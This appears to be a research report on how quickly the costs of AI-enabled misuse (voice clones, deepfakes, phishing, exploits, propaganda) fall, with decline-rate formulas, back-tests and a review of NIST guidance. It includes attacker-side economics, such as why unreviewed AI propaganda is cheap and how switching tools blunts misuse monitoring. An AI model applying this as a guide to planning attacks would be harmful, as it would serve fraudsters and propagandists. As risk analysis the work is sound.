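In early autumn Lambert made a stronger claim about harm, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little seemed to have happened.

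Several critical flaws in widely used software, including the code-hosting product GitLab, were then disclosed during what some people called "Black October". On October 30, Lambert (2026) reprinted the passage in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and wrote that he largely stood by it, "but I'm nervous about it". He added that he was not a cybersecurity expert.

Lambert had been arguing against specific predictions, such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. He still thought such language exaggerated. He said technology companies were plainly having to work much harder on security, but he had not seen public infrastructure fail. He also pointed out that Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would harm nobody until an attacker got people to visit the page.

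But he conceded that he should have defined "fine", and doubted it was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not a catastrophe.

The October disclosures don't settle the disagreement. People often report flaws so that maintainers can fix them, and the number of disclosures rises when defenders search harder. Lambert read reports of overworked incident responders as a sign that "the system" was working, but one would also expect such reports early in a serious deterioration. He mentioned that month's theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but thought it was a poor indicator of new harm from AI because the industry has a long history of hacks.

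Lambert's view that the harm is manageable has held up so far, though the price of a server has had little to do with that. He based it on about two months' experience with GLM-5.3 and wrote before Moonshot AI released the weights of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

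## How fast the cost barriers fell

The costs in these cases date from different years and buy different things, such as a clip, an email or an exploit. An annual decline factor puts them on one scale. If a result costs C0 at first and C1 after t years, the factor is

r = (C0/C1)^(1/t).

If r is 10, the same result costs a tenth as much after each year, and if r is 1, its cost doesn't change. The cost halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln r months, which is a year when r is 2 and about 3.6 months when r is 10.

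In July 2019, Alexander Adam put the cost of faking a voice at "thousands of pounds", which means at least £2,000, or about $2,500. Four and a half years later, in January 2024, Paul Carpenter faked Joe Biden's voice for what he said was $1. These figures imply that the cost fell by a factor of at least about 5.7 per year (2,500^(1/4.5)).

If Adam meant £10,000 by "thousands", r rises only to 8.1, because the formula spreads the error over four and a half years. The unit of comparison matters much more, because Adam's price was for a trained model and Carpenter's was for one clip. If the owner of the 2019 model made 1,000 clips with it, each cost $2.50 and r is only 1.2. If the model's full price is compared with the $150 that Steve Kramer paid for the recording, r is 1.9.

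The estimate of 5.7 is reasonable for a fraudster who needed one clip of a new voice and didn't mind lower quality, but it is a poor measure of how fast the technology improved.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the formula to the main cases. An asterisk marks a later cost that buys something different from the earlier one.

| Misuse | Who discounted it, and when | Stated cost | Later cost | Years | Annual factor | Did the harm follow? |
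| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake public comments, each | Lorica and Loukides, 2019 (AI fakes in general) | $0.96 (2017) | $0.001* (2021) | 4 | 5.6 | It came first, without language models |
| Cloned voice | Nobody; Adam only gave a price, 2019 | $2,500 (2019) | $1* (2024) | 4.5 | 5.7 | Yes for companies, which were worth attacking at the old price; unclear for families |
| High-quality political deepfake, per minute | Hwang, 2018 and 2020; Carlyon, 2023 | $1,900 (2021) | $5* (2025) | 4.6 | 3.6 | Rarely, up to 2024 |
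| Deepfake video from a criminal seller, cheapest offer | Intel 471, 2023 | $300 (2023) | $50* (2025) | 2.3 | 2.2 | Yes, but how much of it was due to price is unknown |
| Targeted phishing, per person | Herley, 2010 | $7.25 (2010) | $0.04* (2024) | 14 | 1.4 | Criminals adopted it; extra losses unknown |
| Exploit for a known flaw, per flaw tried | NCSC, January 2024, without a price | $2.77 (2025) | $2.79 (2026) | 1 | 1.0 | Yes, first reports in late 2026 |
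| Two days' use of a very large hacking model | Lambert, April 2026 | $20,000 | $1,000* (October 2026) | 0.5 | None | Too early to tell |

Only the row on known flaws compares two measurements of roughly the same thing, though the two research teams worked on different sets of flaws.

The last row has no factor because one sum is for a whole server and the other is for a share of one. The formula would square the 20-fold difference over half a year and give an r of 400. It would magnify any error in a comparison over a short period in the same way.

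The choice of prices can affect the estimated rate of decline as much as the choice of dates. The cheapest offers in Kaspersky's two surveys fell 2.2-fold a year, while its claim of a 400-fold drop between the same surveys works out at 13-fold a year.

The phishing row has a different problem. Herley's $7.25 is the minimum wage for an hour of work, and that cost stayed about the same from 2010 until software could do the work. If the whole fall happened in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, r is about 13 for those years and 1 for the 12 before them, so the average of 1.4 doesn't describe any of those years.

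The annual factor is also a poor guide to harm. Fake comments flooded a US regulator while they still cost 96 cents each. Political deepfakes became several hundred times cheaper but remained uncommon. For exploits, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cited Epoch AI data indicating that cyber incidents had stayed flat since Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, although models had become much better at hacking. The lost-pet scam, which high costs had held back, isn't in the table because none of these experts had discounted it.

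### What happened to AI prices in general

Attackers mostly use the same models as everyone else, so studies of AI prices provide a check based on far more data. The simplest measure is the list price per token. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in 2020. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares that with $1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, a fall of about 2-fold a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) starts from the same price but ends with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in February 2025, a fall of almost 4-fold a year.

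Both comparisons understate the decline, because the later models are far better than GPT-3. The other studies therefore try to hold performance constant.

In 2025 Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and looked for the cheapest model that could match each score at later dates. It fitted trends to the prices per token and found that they fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell by a factor of 40 a year.

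The estimated rate of price decline depends heavily on the fitting. Matching GPT-4 on those questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices alone give a decline of about 27-fold a year, but the fitted line starts higher and ends lower, so its decline is 40-fold a year.

The 900-fold figure appears to come from GPT-4o's score on the same questions. The price of matching that score fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, about 62-fold. The 900-fold annual rate holds only if prices kept falling at the same pace for another five months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

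Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a much slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They calculated the cost of running a model on a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price of those tokens. Then they selected the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated how the cost of achieving a given score changed over time.

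They give three reasons why their figures are lower. Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps, so an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and leave out the early years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

The same method gives a rough breakdown of why costs fell. On the science questions, costs fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. Among open-weight models alone, they fell 4.6-fold a year. Any host can offer these models, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running them. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4 in the open-weight figure, which leaves 3.2 for better algorithms. The difference between the 5.3-fold and 4.6-fold rates, a factor of about 1.15, may reflect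 falling profit margins among the closed models.

For software engineering, the skill closest to writing exploits, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the data are consistent with no fall.

Epoch AI revisited the question in September 2026, measuring the cost of answers instead of tokens. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost (0.53^4) remains after a year, a fall of about 13-fold. The annual fall was 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

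Much of the variation comes from how long ago AI first reached a score. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of achieving a score fell 75-fold a year when AI had just reached it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. In their most striking example of a fast early decline, the cost of scoring 75% on the science questions fell 725-fold in under 18 months. That is more than 80-fold a year, far above their average.

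Economists who build price indices get much lower figures. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated an overall capability score for each model and used it to adjust the list prices of several hundred models. The adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, an r of 1.7. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gave more weight to more heavily used models and found that prices fell 71% a year, an r of 3.4.

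These indices cover the whole market, including models a careful buyer would avoid, while an attacker looks for the cheapest model that can do the job. This difference explains only part of the gap, because the cheapest price in Zhu's data for a fairly capable model fell only 2.3-fold a year. Counting tokens instead of finished tasks probably explains some of the rest, since a newer model may need fewer tokens for the same answer. Zhu couldn't establish a decline in price per completed task either, but the token counts all came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered few of the cheapest models, so they don't refute Epoch AI's result.

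Benchmark scores are also only a rough measure of whether two models give "the same result". *From BERT to Frontier Agents* compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier at five times the price. Luna won on 9 of 23 benchmarks and lost on the other 14. On a test of recalling details from long documents, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. The cheaper model would have been much worse for a blackmailer searching stolen mailboxes, but someone writing short emails might not have noticed the difference.

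### The cost of retraining GPT-2

OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it feared misuse, so the cost of training an equivalent model was a barrier. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimated that the original training run used 32 of Google's AI chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. In January 2026 he reported that his program nanochat could train a model with the same score on a set of standard tests for about $73, in three hours on eight H100 GPUs.

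That is a 590-fold drop in seven years, so r is about 2.5. Both cost figures cover one successful run and leave out salaries and failed experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar rate for image recognition, where the computing needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold drop each year before counting cheaper hardware.

Training costs probably fell more slowly than running costs partly because developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. They can train a small model for longer than would otherwise make sense, or train it to imitate a larger one. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much computing in training can cut the computing needed for each use about tenfold.

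### The best performance can cost more each year

The cost of using the newest capabilities often rose while the cost of older ones fell. The philosopher Toby Ord examined tests by METR, a research group that rates AI agents by how long the tasks they can do would take a person, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* The length of these tasks has grown rapidly, and Ord argued that the cost of having agents do them may have grown even faster.

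By his figures, GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and $120 per hour on tasks that take two hours. The total cost per task therefore rose from roughly $10 to $240, about 25 times as much, for a task less than three times as long. On tasks at the limit of its ability, OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour, more than a person would, and it failed at half of them.

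In a related essay, Ord gave a reason to expect this to continue. Developers were improving models through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with rewards for success. He thought it helped mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. Developers can spread the cost of training over all their customers, but users pay for the longer reasoning each time they use the model.

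Ord also tried to measure the trade-off between computing per question and computing for training, from two charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model. Giving the model 100 times as much computing per question raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computing for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times as much computing to match the first gain of roughly 60 points.

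Replying in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed that new capabilities could be expensive to use at first, but doubted that they would stay expensive. Ord's cost comparison included only models that were among the best when they came out, so it couldn't show how the price of the same ability changed later.

Denain's example was a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A model needed 43 million tokens to reach that score in April 2025, and a newer model needed 5 million in December. The total cost fell only about threefold, which implies that each token had become almost three times as expensive. Token prices therefore rose while the cost of reaching the score fell at a rate of about fivefold a year.

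He was less convinced by the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, there were few data points, and training methods had probably improved since. But he also said the price of a fixed ability might fall more slowly in future, because very small models may never become good agents and models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

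Both trends can hold at once, and Gundlach and colleagues measured both in the same data. While a given score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Suppose a record performance costs $100 today, each year's new record costs three times as much as the last, and any given performance becomes ten times cheaper every year:

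| Year | Cost of that year's record performance | Cost of matching the year 0 record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $300 | $10 |
| 2 | $900 | $1 |

Which column matters depends on the misuse. A cloned voice only has to fool a frightened relative on the phone, and because people's hearing doesn't improve from year to year, a convincing clone stays cheap once it becomes cheap. An exploit has to work against software that defenders are also searching with the latest models, so last year's models may find only flaws that have already been fixed. Criminals attacking well-defended targets may therefore face costs closer to the rising column, while those who go after unpatched machines benefit from the falling one.

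The rising cost of the most advanced AI also affects who gets new capabilities first. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke. He thought that people had similarly had access to the same AI for a while, but that this had ended now that companies were selling more expensive tiers. If he is right, it will often be true that only well-funded attackers can afford the newest capability, but it will seldom stay true for long.

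### Why prices differ from costs

All these studies measure prices, which can change even if the cost of running a model stays the same. AI companies have been losing money, and Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors may therefore be subsidizing part of the price decline. He expected the curve to be much flatter if the losses were added back.

Open-weight models give some idea of how large such effects could be. On the competition mathematics test that Gundlach and colleagues used, costs fell by a factor of 11.7 a year among all models but only 4.7 among open-weight ones. Thinner margins, subsidies or a real technical lead could each explain the difference. On the science questions, the two rates were nearly the same.

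An attacker benefits from a low price whatever the reason for it, but the price can rise if a company withdraws a subsidy or hosts stop offering the model. Gundlach and colleagues found that some older models became more expensive after the cheapest hosts dropped them.

Models already on sale rarely get cheaper, so attackers save little when prices fall unless they switch to a new model, which can save them a lot in a single day. In Zhu's data, the prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year, and two months in which new models appeared, February and September 2025, accounted for half of the total decline. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

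Costs also drop suddenly when a capable model becomes small enough to run on a computer the attacker already owns, because each further use then costs little more than electricity. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less.

### Why labour costs fall in jumps

Labour costs fall even less gradually, because wages don't drop when computing gets cheaper. Suppose a targeted email takes 34 minutes of work, worth $20, and $1 of computing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls from $21 to $20.10, and r for that year is about 1.04. If a new model then does all but one minute of the work, the email costs about 69 cents at the same wage, a roughly 30-fold drop with no sign of it in the previous year's figures.

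Costs fall sharply when people no longer need to check the output. More than a quarter of Heiding and colleagues' AI-written emails still needed changes in 2024, so an attacker who wants every email to be good has to read them all. Attackers save that labor by accepting the unchecked emails as good enough.

Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, who signed as Mira, pointed out that the price of a benchmark answer leaves out what businesses spend on retries, checking and having a person approve the work. Mira expected these costs to fall much more slowly. Criminals who can tolerate failures often skip these steps, so mass fraud can become cheap sooner than legitimate work of the same difficulty. But an attacker who gets only one attempt with an exploit still has to pay for testing.

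## Forecasting when a cost barrier will fall

An annual decline factor describes the past, but it can also give a rough date for the end of a cost barrier. Suppose a misuse costs C0 today, the cost falls r-fold a year, and a given class of attacker can pay C*. After t years the cost is C0/r^t, which equals C* when

t = ln(C0/C*)/ln(r).

The crossing date is t years from now. For attackers who want money, C* is the average return on an attempt, which is pV in the profit formula. For attackers with other aims, C* is the most their budget allows.

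A misuse that costs $10,000 has to become 100 times cheaper before someone with $100 can afford it:

| Annual decline factor (r) | Years until $10,000 falls to $100 | Extra years if the true starting cost is $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 13 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Studies of AI prices have produced estimates close to each of these four rates. At the three higher rates, a twofold error in the starting cost moves the forecast date by five months at most, while choosing between r = 5 and r = 40 moves it by more than a year and a half.

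### A probability instead of a date

The published estimates of r vary too much to justify a single date. If an assessor considers the four rates in the table equally likely, the barrier has a 25% chance of falling within 18 months, a 50% chance within two years and a 75% chance within three. It also has a 25% chance of lasting more than six years. Averaging the rates first would give r = 15 and an answer of 1.7 years, which would not show that the barrier could last more than six.

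It is often easier to choose a date first and then calculate how fast the cost must fall. To reach C* within T years, it must fall by a factor of at least (C0/C*)^(1/T) a year. In the example, the required annual fall is 100-fold if T is one year, 10-fold if it is two and 4.6-fold if it is three. Someone whose assessment will stay in use for two years therefore needs only the chance that the cost falls at least 10-fold a year, which is 50% with these weights.

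Equal weights are a guess. Records of how other technologies became cheaper might supply something better.

### What other technologies show

Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use the name "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year, which is what the crossing formula assumes. Under Wright's law, which dates from 1936, the cost instead falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20% and the total doubles every three months, 41% of the original cost remains after a year, so r is 2.4.

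Wright's law and Moore's law predict the same path for costs as long as production grows at a steady exponential rate. If growth in the use of AI slowed, only Wright's law would predict a slower fall in cost. In tests on past data, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so switching from one to the other would usually have made little difference to a forecast.

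Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how large errors in cost forecasts tend to be. They collected the yearly costs of 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they started from a past year, calculated the average change in cost over the previous five years, and projected it up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

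In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, because a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. If K is the typical size of a shock, and the forecaster estimated the trend from m yearly changes, the variance of the error after τ years is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the second from uncertainty about the trend. The second term is larger when τ exceeds m, so when a forecast's horizon is longer than the period its data cover, its accuracy depends mainly on having the right trend.

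The actual errors grew with time much as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the model matched the errors well at nearly every horizon.

They then applied it to solar panels, whose cost had fallen by about 10% a year. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They also calculated that solar's chance of undercutting a rival that started at a third of the price and stayed there would reach 50% after about 11 years. The crossing formula gives the same answer (ln 3/0.10). A criminal who can either hire a person or use software faces a similar choice, with the person's wage as the fixed price.

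### What a short series of AI prices can support

Farmer and Lafond's method needs at least four yearly cost changes, because with only three the expected squared error is infinite. Gundlach and colleagues estimated AI price declines from 19 months of data, too few for four yearly changes. Quarterly prices would provide more observations, but AI prices fall in jumps, so quarterly changes are not much like the yearly changes used to test the method.

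AI prices have also fallen faster than any cost in the test, where the fastest decline was about 2.3-fold a year, for DNA sequencing. Transistor costs fell about 1.6-fold a year. Technologies that improved faster were less predictable, and Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to that relationship. Extended to a 10-fold annual decline, one curve gives a K of 0.9 and the other about 1.8, but neither was fitted to any data near that rate.

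Suppose, nevertheless, that an assessor had four yearly changes in the price of a misuse and they averaged 10-fold. The simple version of the model, without runs of good and bad years, gives these chances that $10,000 will have fallen to $100:

| Years from now | If K is 0.9 | If K is 1.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 83% | 69% |
| 4 | 92% | 78% |

With the higher K, a barrier forecast to last two years has a 17% chance of falling within one year and a 22% chance of lasting more than four. Real AI price series are shorter than the one assumed here, so forecasts based on them should have ranges at least as wide.

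AI misuse costs are likely to be harder to forecast than the costs in Farmer and Lafond's test, for two reasons. First, they left out the 13 technologies whose costs showed no clear decline, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. An assessor doesn't know in advance whether a misuse belongs in that group. Second, Farmer and Lafond had trouble finding constant units, because products such as television sets change from decade to decade. A convincing fake or a working exploit is at least as hard to define as a unit.

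### When part of the cost stays put

The formula so far treats the cost of an attack as a single number, but an attack has several steps, and some of them don't get cheaper when AI does. If steps that make up 20% of the cost can't be automated, the total can fall at most fivefold, even if everything else becomes free.

Say that A is the part of the cost that falls r-fold a year and B is the part that stays the same. The time to the crossing date is then

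t = ln(A/(C* − B))/ln(r),

and an attacker who can pay only B or less never gets there. Take an attack that costs $10,000, of which $8,000 becomes ten times cheaper every year. The total is $2,800 after one year and $2,080 after two. An attacker with $2,500 has to wait about 14 months. Applying r = 10 to the whole $10,000 would have given seven months, and would have predicted that an attacker with $100 could join in after two years.

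For bank fraud, most of the total cost did not fall. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research examined thefts from American consumers' accounts in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011). US rules limit a customer's liability to $50, and most banks refund everything. If anyone with a password could move money irreversibly and without a trace, dishonest customers could send their own savings to themselves, report a fraud and collect the refund. Florêncio and Herley inferred that banks must make such transfers very hard.

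This is why thieves need money mules. In one example from the paper, a thief sends $9,000 from a stolen account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires the remaining $8,100 to the thief. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the customer and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief has therefore gained $8,100 at the mule's expense.

Sellers offered stolen passwords for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts. Florêncio and Herley concluded that at least 95% of the value went to whoever could empty an account. If costs divide the same way, free passwords would cut the cost of the whole theft by only about 5%. The 5% figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from anonymous advertisements and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published report of a completed sale.

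The supply of money mules mattered more than their price. Florêncio and Herley cite a Cisco estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every mule. With that surplus, cheaper password theft does not lead to more emptied accounts, so a forecast of the price of stealing a password could have been accurate without predicting losses.

But a mule is someone whom a thief has persuaded to send money irreversibly. A fraudster who can persuade the victim to do that needs neither a mule nor a password, and language models can do the persuading. Florêncio and Herley limited their conclusions to password theft from US consumers, so the bottleneck may be different when victims send the money themselves.

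They also gave a reason to expect C* to fall. New thieves keep arriving while theft is profitable, which leaves less for each and prompts banks to improve their defences. If C* falls 1.5-fold a year while the cost falls 5-fold, the ratio of the cost to C* falls only 3.3-fold a year. The barrier in the first example would then last 3.8 years instead of 2.9.

### Propaganda with a human reviewer

Checking a model's output is another cost that cheaper computing doesn't reduce, though better models can make it unnecessary. Micah Musser of Georgetown University modelled this cost for propagandists in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. News reports about Russian operations suggested that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. On average, a post cost about 44 cents when written by a person and about one cent when written by a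 language model.

If a person checks every draft, each usable post costs

(h/k + i)/u,

where h is the cost of a post written by hand, k is how many times faster it is to check a draft than to write one, i is the model's fee per draft, and u is the share of drafts that are usable. With h at 44 cents, k at 6, i at one cent and u at 75%, a usable post costs about 11 cents. If the fee falls tenfold, the post still costs about 10 cents. Dropping the reviewer and posting everything would cut the cost to a single cent.

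Musser ran the cost model with 10,000 combinations of assumptions, because nobody knows the true values. On average, using a language model became worthwhile once 25% of its drafts were usable. With 75% usable, it cut costs by about two-thirds, saving $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts, though the 95% interval ran from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Uncertainty about the language model's fee accounted for almost none of that range.

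The important date for a propaganda campaign is when propagandists stop checking AI-written drafts, and a price series can't predict it. Musser thought most campaigns in 2023 would still want a reviewer, except those meant only to distract people, where quality didn't matter. He also noted that running a network of fake accounts may cost more than writing the posts.

Defenders can also raise costs by monitoring for misuse, but only by as much as it would cost a propagandist to switch to the next-best tool. In Musser's cost model, a company that detects misuse closes the propagandist's account, and opening another takes half an hour to two hours of work. If the only alternative is writing by hand, detecting about 4% of posts makes the language model not worth using. But if the propagandist can switch to an open model that produces 70% usable drafts instead of 75%, monitoring can add at most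 about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

### The SHA-1 forecast

Cryptographers have long had to estimate when an attack will become affordable, and at least one of their forecasts is old enough to check. It concerned SHA-1, a hash function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures cover only the fingerprint, so anyone who can produce a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, may be able to get a harmless file signed and transfer the signature to a harmful one.

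In October 2012, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier posted *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, which contains a calculation by Jesse Walker of Intel. The best attack known at the time needed about 2^60 SHA-1 computations. Walker assumed each took 2^14 processor cycles, so one server would need 2^13 years, or about 8,200. Renting a server for a year cost roughly $350, so with some rounding a collision would cost $2.77 million.

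Walker then assumed that the computing power a dollar could rent would double every 18 months, an r of 1.6, and that the attack would not improve. On those assumptions, a collision would cost $700,000 by 2015, $173,000 by 2018 and $43,000 by 2021. He judged that organised criminals could afford one by 2018 and that a university research project could by 2021.

He warned that graphics processors, custom chips or better mathematics could bring those dates forward, and he wanted people to start replacing SHA-1 immediately. MIT Technology Review's *Faster Computation Will Damage the Internet's Integrity* (2012) repeated the warning but described the "ample time" that remained as good news.

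Schneier's readers soon found problems with the inputs. One calculated that a new Intel chip needed about 2^8 cycles per computation, not 2^14, which would make the attack 64 times cheaper. Another thought that the server Amazon rented out at that price was about a tenth as powerful as the one Walker had described, which would make the attack more expensive. A third wrote that the main uncertainty was the attack method itself, since a thousandfold improvement to it could appear the next morning.

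Later estimates and attacks can be set against Walker's curve:

| Year | Walker's forecast | Later estimate or attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 (projection) |
| 2017 | About $275,000 (interpolated) | $110,000 to $560,000 for the larger part of the first real collision |
| 2020 | About $69,000 (interpolated) | About $11,000 |

The 2015 projection came from researchers who had used graphics processors to attack the core of SHA-1. Schneier told Threatpost that he had thought he was "being accurate" given the information he had at the time (*Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away*).

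The difference mattered because browser makers had based a deadline on the falling cost of computing. According to CIO's *SHA-1 hashing algorithm could succumb to $75K attack, researchers say*, most browsers were to stop accepting SHA-1 certificates after January 1, 2017. An industry group was considering letting companies issue such certificates for an extra year. Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin urged it not to in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1* (2015), citing their new cost projections. The first public collision came in February 2017, less than two months after the browsers' deadline.

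That collision took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines. Renting the hardware for the larger part of the computation would have cost $560,000 at Amazon's list price, or $110,000 for a buyer willing to wait for spare capacity. Walker's curve passes between the two figures, but partly by luck, because the attack needed more than eight times as many SHA-1 computations as he had assumed and graphics processors helped make up for it.

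By 2020, Leurent and Peyrin had cut the work for a collision about 11-fold, from 2^64.7 to 2^61.2 computations on the same graphics processor, by making better use of each partial solution (*SHA-1 is a Shambles*). On rented gaming cards, a collision would cost about $11,000. With the old algorithm, it would have cost around $124,000, nearly twice what Walker's curve gives for that year. Hardware costs had therefore fallen more slowly than Walker forecast, but the better algorithm brought the price down to a sixth of his figure.

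Leurent and Peyrin also carried out a more dangerous attack, in which the attacker chooses how both files begin. They estimated its cost at $45,000 but paid about $75,000, because prices were higher then and they lost some time in preparation. They used the result to show how to impersonate someone in PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email. Academic researchers had thus carried out a harder attack than the one Walker expected a university to manage a year later.

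A forecast for AI that counted only hardware would also overestimate how long costs take to fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs for open-weight models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year, and attributed a factor of about 1.4 to cheaper hardware. At the hardware rate alone, a cost of $10,000 would take almost 14 years to fall to $100, compared with three years at the full rate.

### Two back-tests

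The first test case is a view Musser quotes from a 2020 workshop, held soon after OpenAI released GPT-3. Some participants thought human labour "may still be more cost-effective" than a model for producing disinformation. Others disagreed, but both sides wanted someone to study the economics.

The necessary figures were already public. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens, so a 40-token post cost about a quarter of a cent. Reporters had by then published Russian propagandists' wages and quotas, which work out to at least 46 cents per post. With C0 at a quarter of a cent and C* at 46 cents, t is negative, so the price of generating text was no longer a barrier.

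Human labour could still have been cheaper than GPT-3 if a person had to check the output. Suppose checking a draft took half as long as writing a post. GPT-3 would then have been cheaper if slightly more than half of its drafts were usable. Anyone with access to the model could have estimated that share by generating 100 posts and counting the usable ones, so nobody had to forecast it.

Signs of use came later. Musser reports that in 2023 networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because nobody had checked the output. He suspects that ease of use influences propagandists more than capability does, and that some state agencies have little reason to save money. The crossing date therefore did not reliably indicate when propagandists would start using the technology, although it correctly showed that cost would not stop them.

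The second test is Nathan Lambert's argument of April 2026. He estimated that running a model like Claude Mythos Preview would take a server costing $10,000 a day. An attacker who needed the server for two days and had $1,000 would have to wait for the cost to fall 20-fold. In 2025, Epoch AI had published annual decline factors of 9 to 900, with 40 for one well-known benchmark. The cost would fall 20-fold in 1.4 years at a factor of 9, ten months at 40 and five months at 900, which gives dates from September 2026 to August 2027.

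By October 2026, Epoch AI's own researchers had spent about $1,000 of computing per Firefox release on a nearly comparable model. That is barely inside the range, and the saving came from sharing a server, which the formula did not account for.

Paying by the token was already common in April, when a long hacking run at Mythos Preview's price would have cost about $425. If C0 is $425, an attacker with $1,000 faced no cost barrier and only had to wait for someone to release a good enough open-weight model.

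## How risk assessments treat cost, and what they should record

Nobody can calculate when attackers will be able to afford a misuse without a record of what it costs, who could pay and when the figure was current. Official guidance and AI companies' safety frameworks mostly cover what a model can do. They include less about what an attacker would pay to have the model do it, and very little about how that price will change.

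### Official guidance

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives the most attention to attackers' costs. The US standards agency released these voluntary guidelines for developers as a second draft. Developers should list who might misuse a model, the steps involved and which of them the model helps with. They should then estimate the likelihood and the harm, taking into account whether the model would "decrease the cost" of an attack. An appendix on hacking recommends looking for targets that yield too little to justify a skilled person's time but could become worthwhile with automation, the same people Herley's targeted attacker left alone.

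The appendix also shows how to estimate harm from time saved. If a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker can make 25% more attacks (1/0.8 = 1.25), so estimated harm rises by 25%. In spear phishing, automation cut about 34 minutes of work to one, so the same calculation gives 34 times the harm. That is hard to believe if thieves still need money mules. NIST warns that the relationship is unlikely to be linear, because extra targets may be harder to attack, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers.

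NIST asks developers to forecast a new model's capabilities and to update their risk estimates when circumstances change. But it doesn't ask them, in either the main guidance or the hacking appendix, to forecast what an attack will cost. The nearest equivalent is a "margin of safety", an allowance for what attackers will learn after a model's release. Developers could include falling prices in that margin, but NIST doesn't suggest it.

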